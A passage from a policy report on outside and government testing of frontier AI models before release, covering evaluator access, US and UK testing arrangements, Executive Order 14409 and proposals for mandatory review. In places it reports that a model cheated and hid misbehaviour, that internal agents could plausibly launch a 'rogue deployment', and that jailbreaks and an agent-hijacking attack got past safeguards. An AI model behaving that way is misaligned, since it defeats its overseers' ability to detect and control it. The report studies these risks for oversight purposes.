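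Under this proposal, the evaluator's testing time grows with the developer's own use of the model, so a late final checkpoint does less damage. But a company in a hurry could limit access to a new version to nine people, and one evaluator cannot test everything a large company produces. Outsiders would also find it hard to know when the tenth person got access.

### Leaks and the cost of hosting evaluators

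Developers have real secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator with detailed access to a model's outputs could work out some of its internal design. Notes on how to get around the model's safeguards would be useful to criminals. An evaluator that works for several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

The usual remedies limit what an evaluator can take away. Testers can send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, use accounts that expire, and read sensitive documents only on site. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has mapped kinds of access against kinds of risk in a Google-supported project, and proposes common access tiers. Most of the technical risk depends on the kind of access. Evaluators who can only send prompts learn little more about a model's design in their fourth week than in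 their first. But a longer window raises the chance that news of an unreleased product leaks, which matters to a company trying to surprise its rivals.

An evaluator that signs a confidentiality agreement may gain more time and better access but lose some of its freedom to report what it finds. METR tested both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its reports. METR wrote that the review of the Sol report did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. It also wrote that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

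Hosting evaluators also takes staff time. The LessWrong commenter recalled that keeping a model running for METR was a "big pain" while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems, and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and following a common standard, so that the two sides do not have to renegotiate every detail. Both ideas would take little effort and would help most in the weeks before a launch, when time is shortest.

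### Days or depth of access

Some evaluators want to see more of the model and the company developing it, which more testing time alone would not allow. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data and the ability to train the model further. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal workings.

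Deeper access can save time. An evaluator who can see the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word needs fewer samples to estimate how often the model would give a dangerous answer. Charnock and colleagues accept that this can partly make up for a short testing window. But deeper access also creates work, because an evaluator with the model's internal data needs time to study it. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of access are not substitutes for one another. For instance, a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator with complete information about the model's training data.

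METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives the strongest reason to care about depth of access. The model had openly cheated and concealed misbehaviour, which METR found oddly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a later model looked better behaved, METR would have to ask whether it had just learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle that question, which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The Future of Life Institute (2026) made a related point about draft European rules on the Commission's own access to models, arguing that some systemic risks cannot be found by sending a model requests from outside.

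The depth of an evaluation can also depend on access to people and documents. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research, it saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Much of the evidence was not public, and an evaluator could not have obtained that material by testing the model for longer.

Still, the objection is weaker for evaluators who get only a week. Apollo had two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 but not enough time to develop its experiments, and deeper access would probably have given it more to do. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and most of what it could not establish depended on deeper access. These are only two cases, with different evaluators and questions, but they suggest that the first few extra days help a great deal, and that beyond two or three weeks a developer may help evaluators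 more by giving them access to its files than by giving them more time.

Evaluators who work inside the company could get both. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to provide them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for a written agreement covering access, security, independence and legal protection. It warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment, and suggests rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too close to the company. Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical. They report that disputes over publication have already arisen, and fear that evaluation on the developers' terms will become normal.

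### Reviews that do not wait for a launch

All the windows in the table end at public release, but a model can do harm before then. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points to misuse by insiders and to AI agents that pursue their own aims inside the company. If a developer has been using a model for months, an evaluator who arrives two weeks before launch has missed much of the period of risk.

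METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a periodic review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March that did not depend on their launch plans. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Testing a single product before its launch probably would not have supported a finding about how four companies use their models internally.

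A fixed calendar also weakens the pressure to hurry, because no release is delayed while evaluators work, and it can make the next launch review quicker. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from the spring exercise, so METR did not have to start from scratch. But a developer can train and release a much more capable model between two reviews, so periodic reviews work best alongside some testing at launch, at least for models that make a large advance. The reviews are also voluntary, and the companies most likely to skimp on testing may be the least likely to take part.

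Evaluators' capacity is also limited. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from inside the field that describes METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR lists six reports on models it evaluated in partnership with developers in 2025. For 2026 it lists two, along with two periodic exercises, the second from August to October. A guarantee of 20 business days for every frontier model would be of little use if evaluators had no staff available to do the testing.

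## Early access for government testers in the United States and Britain

Unlike private evaluators, government testers can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and they do not depend on developers for money. But neither the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) nor Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can force a developer to hand over a model. Both rely on promises that developers have made since 2023, and in September 2026 the British institute lost some of its access for several weeks.

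### From pledges to agreements

In July 2023 seven American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that people inside and outside their companies would test their models before release. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, developers and governments agreed to work together on testing new models, and Britain set up the institute that became UK AISI. These promises didn't specify how many days testers would get or set a penalty for breaking them.

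President Biden had added a legal duty in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the European AI Act. Developers had to share their results but not the models, and they did not have to wait for a reply before release. A company could comply by reporting the results of two days of testing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

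In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and would work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that such memoranda are not legally binding.

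CAISI announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. By 11 May the Commerce Department had removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), but CAISI continued testing.

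### What is public about the terms

The announcements leave out most of the terms that would protect testing time.

| Arrangement | Developer's duty | Length of access | Kind of access | Must release wait for results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | Test inside and outside the company (voluntary) | None given | None given | No government approval needed |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Report training plans and test results (binding) | None | Information only | No |
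| US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Give access to major new models (not legally binding) | None published | Before and after release | No such duty published |
| CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Exact duty not published | None published | Before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | No such duty published |
| UK AISI's access | None in law | None published | Before release, by consent | No |

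None of the announcements mentions a duty to notify testers of a coming launch. Testers need notice to plan their work. If CAISI first hears of a model a week before launch, it has at most a week to test the model before release, however generous its access is otherwise.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the most detail about the access testers get. Developers "frequently" provide model versions with reduced or no safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased. But NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary and mentions no duty to wait for CAISI's findings. The published terms set no minimum or maximum testing period.

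Even less is public about the British arrangements. On its website, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) mentions a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Anthropic writes that it already submits its systems to both CAISI and UK AISI before deployment, but this does not commit the company to submitting its next model.

### What the testers found

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They examined its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed for that purpose. Anthropic received the findings before launch. The institutes' joint report, published that November, described the testing time as limited without giving the number of days, and did not record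 any change that Anthropic made in response.

In July 2025, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. CAISI used this time to learn how the system worked, then tested the released version and found two security flaws. An attacker who combined these with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that September that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. The early access evidently helped, but users already had the product when CAISI found the flaws.

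UK AISI had longer, as it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that would not refuse harmful requests. The institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its software, its policies and the training of its automated filters in response. Because the work was not tied to a single launch, the institute could report a flaw, wait for OpenAI to fix it and test again.

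These accounts come from OpenAI, and a company is more likely to publicise the flaws it fixed than the ones it did not fix. Still, they are specific enough to show that government testers find real problems and that developers sometimes act quickly on them.

### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary access can begin as soon as both sides agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argues that it is unclear what authority would let a president order developers to submit their models, whereas existing law already allows them to volunteer. By volunteering, developers would also avoid the anger that would follow if they knowingly released a model that threatened critical systems, and perhaps head off stricter rules. Legislation is slower. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), most of the measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would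 not take effect for 18 months.

Another advantage is that developers can trust the testers. OpenAI showed UK AISI unfinished safeguards, which a company might not show to a regulator that could fine it for their defects. Governments also offer developers expertise in return. A developer cannot easily check its model's answer about a nerve agent against what weapons scientists know, because much of that knowledge is classified.

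These arrangements work best when the developer has time to spare. A voluntary agreement does little to reduce what a company gains by hurrying. A company that refuses access or offers only three days may lose some of the government's goodwill, but it pays no fine and can launch on schedule.

### The dispute over British access

By 9 September 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

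On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and both companies declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the government to extend access to international partners.

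It is unclear how many other models the institute missed. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed that it had withheld its models.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), summarising the Telegraph's account in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted at least a month, though, because Anthropic had already withheld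 Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. At the current pace of releases, an institute could miss several launches in that time.

American developers can again share models with UK AISI without running afoul of the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but they do not have to. The institute needs the goodwill of both the developers and the White House, and in September it may have lost the White House's while still having the developers'. Anthropic had good reason to think that refusing a White House request would have serious consequences, because earlier in 2026 the US government had stopped it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The company faced no comparable consequences for bypassing the British.

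Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give UK AISI the power to demand models. Even that power might not have helped in September, because a British law cannot cancel an American export control. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer subject to both rules would probably launch later in Britain than in America, and the institute would still miss the weeks before the American launch.

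The American reason for going first is reasonable to a degree. A model that can find unknown flaws in software becomes more dangerous as more people get access to it, at least until someone fixes the flaws. But excluding UK AISI for this reason is odd, because it belongs to the government of a close intelligence ally and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which would have to defend British systems against the same model.

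### Two governments and the same few weeks

Suppose a developer has a finished model 30 days before launch, the longest period of American access that Executive Order 14409 envisages. If both governments test at the same time, each gets 30 days. If the Americans go first and take 20 days, the British get 10. If the Americans take all 30, the British get none unless the developer postpones the launch. When the Americans go first, any delay in their testing, for example because a test breaks down, also leaves the British less time.

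A queue also becomes impractical as more governments join it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with institutes like Britain's. If Britain and those ten each took a week in turn, the last would finish after eleven weeks, longer than any access period described so far for a single launch.

Testing side by side avoids this, as the two institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. They could also divide the work so that the developer doesn't have to answer the same questions twice. For instance, the British institute might test for biological misuse while the American one uses classified material to test for cyber threats. Each would then depend on the other's results, so they would have to keep sharing findings even when relations are bad.

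Making the British testers wait may also mean that the developer learns of some flaws only when it has little time left to fix them. Judging by what the companies have published, the British testers find more flaws than the American ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since some of its findings could be classified.

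### CAISI's resources and the halt to its reports

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, a third of it from a loan. UK AISI has a little under $90 million, almost six times as much, and more than three times the staff. Transformer nevertheless describes CAISI's experts as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, but they lack influence as well as money. They seem to have tested Mythos and Fable only days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw them in June, and their results appear to have had little effect on the decision.

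The organisation has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed the organisation's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as a "tiny" division without a permanent leader. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This arrangement could give the testers more influence over launch decisions, but it could also make it harder for them to report findings the White House would rather not hear.

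A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. That would make it harder for an administration to sideline CAISI, but its budget would still be less than a quarter of its British counterpart's, and developers could still refuse it access.

In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews while the government put its new executive order into effect, though internal testing was to continue. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed its report. The instruction followed growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter on 26 June to let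 CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned businesses about unsafe models. In November CAISI was still not publishing its research.

Some secrecy is reasonable because detailed findings could help criminals, but an attacker learns nothing useful from the length of a test. CAISI could withhold its findings and still publish the date it received each model, the version it tested and the release date. Without those dates, the public cannot tell whether a developer gave American testers two days or 30.

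## The United States' 30-day access window

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other organisations receive them. While the government was putting the order into effect that month, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. The access arrangement did not exist yet at the end of June, but by then the government had forced one company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to limit a launch.

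### What section 3 provides

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark to measure models' cyber capabilities. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The director must first consult several officials, but CAISI is not on the list.

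The order considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. Keeping the benchmark secret makes some sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. But a developer then can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. It has to ask the NSA, and the order sets no deadline for a reply.

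The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered. Developers can also give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already released a model this way in April, when it announced Claude Mythos and gave it only to selected companies, including technology firms and banks.

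Under a final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Like most executive orders, this one creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Section 3 does not cover models that change during the window, so no rule restarts the count if a developer trains its model further on day 20. An analysis in Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold, published or classified, should be only a first screen, backed up by checks for later training that changes a model's capabilities.

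### The window on a calendar

Suppose three developers each plan to release a covered model to trusted partners on 1 October 2026 and to the public four weeks later.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 1 September | Government gets access | | |
| Monday 28 September | | Government gets access | |
| Thursday 1 October | Partners get access | Partners get access | Partners get access |
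| Thursday 29 October | Public release | Public release | Public release |
| Government access before partners | 30 days | 3 days | None |
| Allowed under the order? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developer B complies because three days is within "up to 30", and Developer C complies because the framework is voluntary. The 30 days are therefore the maximum access the framework provides for, and they are counted back from the release to partners. Developer A's government testers have had the model for 58 days when the public gets it, but they would have had only 30 if A had released it to everyone on 1 October.

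Press accounts often left out these details. For example, WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes exclusive government access for 30 days before public release. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American maximum is about as long as the European Code's example of 20 business days, but the European figure is a starting point for how long testing should take.

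None of the three developers has to test its own model for even a day. The government does not have to test it either, or tell the developer what it finds. The White House said in a post, quoted in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), that developers would share "cutting-edge cyber models" so that the government could secure critical infrastructure and strengthen its own defences. An agency that spent the 30 days using a model to find and repair holes in its own software would serve that purpose, even if nobody checked the model's safeguards.

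The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

### From 90 days to 30

The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have allowed access for up to 90 days. Gold reports in *Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday* that some AI companies wanted a much shorter period, such as 14 days.

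Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, had all spoken to the president since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks had also reportedly warned him that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory.

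Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then revived the order. WIRED's sources say executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models were becoming too powerful for the White House to put off an order forever. Trump approved the new version on 1 June because he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

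Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter window and a voluntary framework, and says he and another official pushed for the clause against licensing. But the May draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was already voluntary and included the clause, so if Sacks won those two points, he did so before the cancelled ceremony. The only substantive change to section 3 between the two versions was the cut in the window from 90 days to 30.

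Companies bargained hard over the maximum even though a developer could have offered 14 days under the 90-day draft, or none. Officials can come to expect a published maximum, so a company that offered 14 days out of 90 might have looked uncooperative. The maximum would also have mattered a great deal if Sacks was right that the review could become mandatory.

Sacks called the change a "game changer" because it let developers comply without delaying new models (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). On his account, the shorter window was meant to fit into the time developers already take between finishing a model and releasing it. He may have been too optimistic. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only 15 days before the launch, and a developer on a similar schedule would have to delay its release to give the government 30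 days with a nearly finished model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order as an important step. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also supported it, but told O'Brien that the NSA director had too much discretion. He feared that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

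### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Late on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

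The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later played down the finding in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company gave the same exploit task to its own older and smaller models, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

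In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks, because it did not think anyone could yet make a model completely resistant to them.

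To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. By the company's own figures, the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days off the market.

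In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that the power came from a statute and followed a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, the company promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help them test it. It did not commit to a specific number of days of early access.

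### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House asked it to hold back the general launch. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Wednesday 24 June that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

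OpenAI opened a limited preview to around 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI sent officials a list of names, and they gave feedback. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says only that the partners were ones "whose participation has been shared with the government". It adds that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Altman began his social media post about the limited preview with "Bad news".

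The preview gave testers more time. Human experts continued trying to break the safeguards, work that was planned to last two weeks (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that day that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, but did not say what they were or whether the testing had prompted them. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

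Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for the launch. A White House official then rejected the term, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not publish it. Although the benchmark and thresholds are classified, the framework itself is not, and the White House chose to keep it private, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

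Officials presented the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. Those present agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported, but the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Semafor had reported before the meeting that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way, and that companies without a briefing would find it complicated to decide whether to join. A small developer that wasn't briefed has to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms that its largest competitors have seen.

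The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering extending it to these models. The exemption matters because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is out, so the only chance to act is before release. It also excludes many of the strongest Chinese models, although a voluntary American framework was unlikely to cover them anyway.

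Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework's text was still not public at the start of December 2026, but some of the practice is visible. The September dispute over UK AISI arose from a policy that American agencies test every new frontier model first. That policy is hard to reconcile with a framework in which a developer may offer the government three days or none.

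### The argument that this is licensing

Under a licensing system, a company normally cannot sell a product until an authority approves it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the United States now has the functional equivalent for frontier models. No single step created it, but the government decides in secret what standard a model must meet and who gets early access, and after June every developer knew what could happen to a company that displeased the government. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 only two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The Center therefore regards the export controls as an implicit threat behind every later request.

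The Center's main worry is abuse. A president could hold back one company's model while allowing one from a rival his family had invested in, or give one political party early access before an election, without anyone outside finding out. These cases are hypothetical, and the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

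Writers with quite different politics have concluded that the arrangement amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours faster technological progress, complains in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a licence. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* also treats the arrangement as licensing in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal of Fable the worst version of a licensing regime, because it came after release and followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

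The administration answers that Section 3 of the order disclaims licensing, that testing is voluntary, and that OpenAI itself chose to limit its launch. This is a good legal answer. An article in Just Security points out that the order could not have created a mandatory permit anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow one, and predicts that the courts would quickly stop an attempt.

But the Commerce Department took Fable off the market without a permit system. It used export controls, which rest on separate legal powers, and it can presumably do so again. A developer considering refusing a request has to take that into account despite the order's disclaimers, so the critics are right about the pressure. But "licensing" suggests a more predictable process than this one, since an applicant for a licence usually knows what to submit, how long the authority has to decide and how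 to appeal.

### What happened to testing time

GPT-5.6 and Fable were both delayed in June and July. GPT-5.6's delay came before its general launch, and testers used the extra time. Fable's came after launch, so customers went without the model while Anthropic repaired one narrow weakness. Nineteen days is nearly half of the six weeks that Amodei later considered a very substantial delay.

A penalty encourages longer testing only if it falls mainly on developers that test too little. In the earlier illustration with two developers, a penalty of 3 for short testing made long testing the better choice. Suppose instead that the government's intervention takes 3 from a developer however long it has tested. Long testing then gives 3 if the rival tests long and –1 if the rival tests short. Short testing gives 5 and 1 in the same cases, so it is still better by 2 in each.

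The Fable case looks similar. Anthropic had tested the model for weeks, partly with the government, and lost it over a flaw that outside researchers reported after the launch. Longer testing might have found that flaw first. But if every model has some narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic believes, another month of testing would reduce the risk of a recall without coming close to removing it. A developer might even decide to launch sooner and earn what it can before the government steps in.

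Case-by-case intervention can also make the race worse, because an order against one company gives its rivals time to catch up, whereas a minimum testing period holds every developer back equally. In June the government happened to delay the two leading developers within two weeks of each other, which limited how much either could gain from the other's delay, but no published rule ensures that this will happen next time.

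The pressure may still have done some good. Developers now have a strong reason to show dangerous models to the government early, and Anthropic promised expanded access as soon as it had its models back. Altman expected the process to go much more smoothly with OpenAI's next model. If officials have since settled into a routine of taking the full 30 days, developers can plan for a month of testing, and the 30-day maximum will in practice become a minimum for covered models. Officials could still shorten that minimum for one company and lengthen it for another. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release.

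## Proposals for mandatory review before release

Executive Order 14409 lets each developer decide whether to give the government 30 days, three days or none. In the summer of 2026, two developers, the head of a third, a group of House members and a think tank proposed stricter arrangements. All five proposals would have outsiders examine frontier models or the companies that make them, but only some would require developers to wait for the result before releasing a model. None sets a minimum number of days.

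OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, and would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published about a week later, combines testing by developers, reviews by independent evaluators and a government agency that could punish violations. In July Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision.

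The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would rely on licensed private assessors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In *Check Before Launch* (2026), an August memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton argued that a model that fails its review should not reach the public.

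| Proposal | Who it covers | Who tests | How long | Must release wait? | Who can block it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models above 10²⁵ operations, from developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | The developer, plus an independent evaluator | "Sufficient" time, no number | Not clearly | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Fines that rise with global revenue; bans on further releases |
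| OpenAI | The most capable models, threshold left open | CAISI | A deadline for CAISI, no number | Yes, until CAISI finishes or the deadline passes | Nobody | Not specified |
| Hassabis | Models that reach set benchmark scores | An industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies | Up to 30 days | Not at first, later yes | The standards body, at the later stage | No release in the US |
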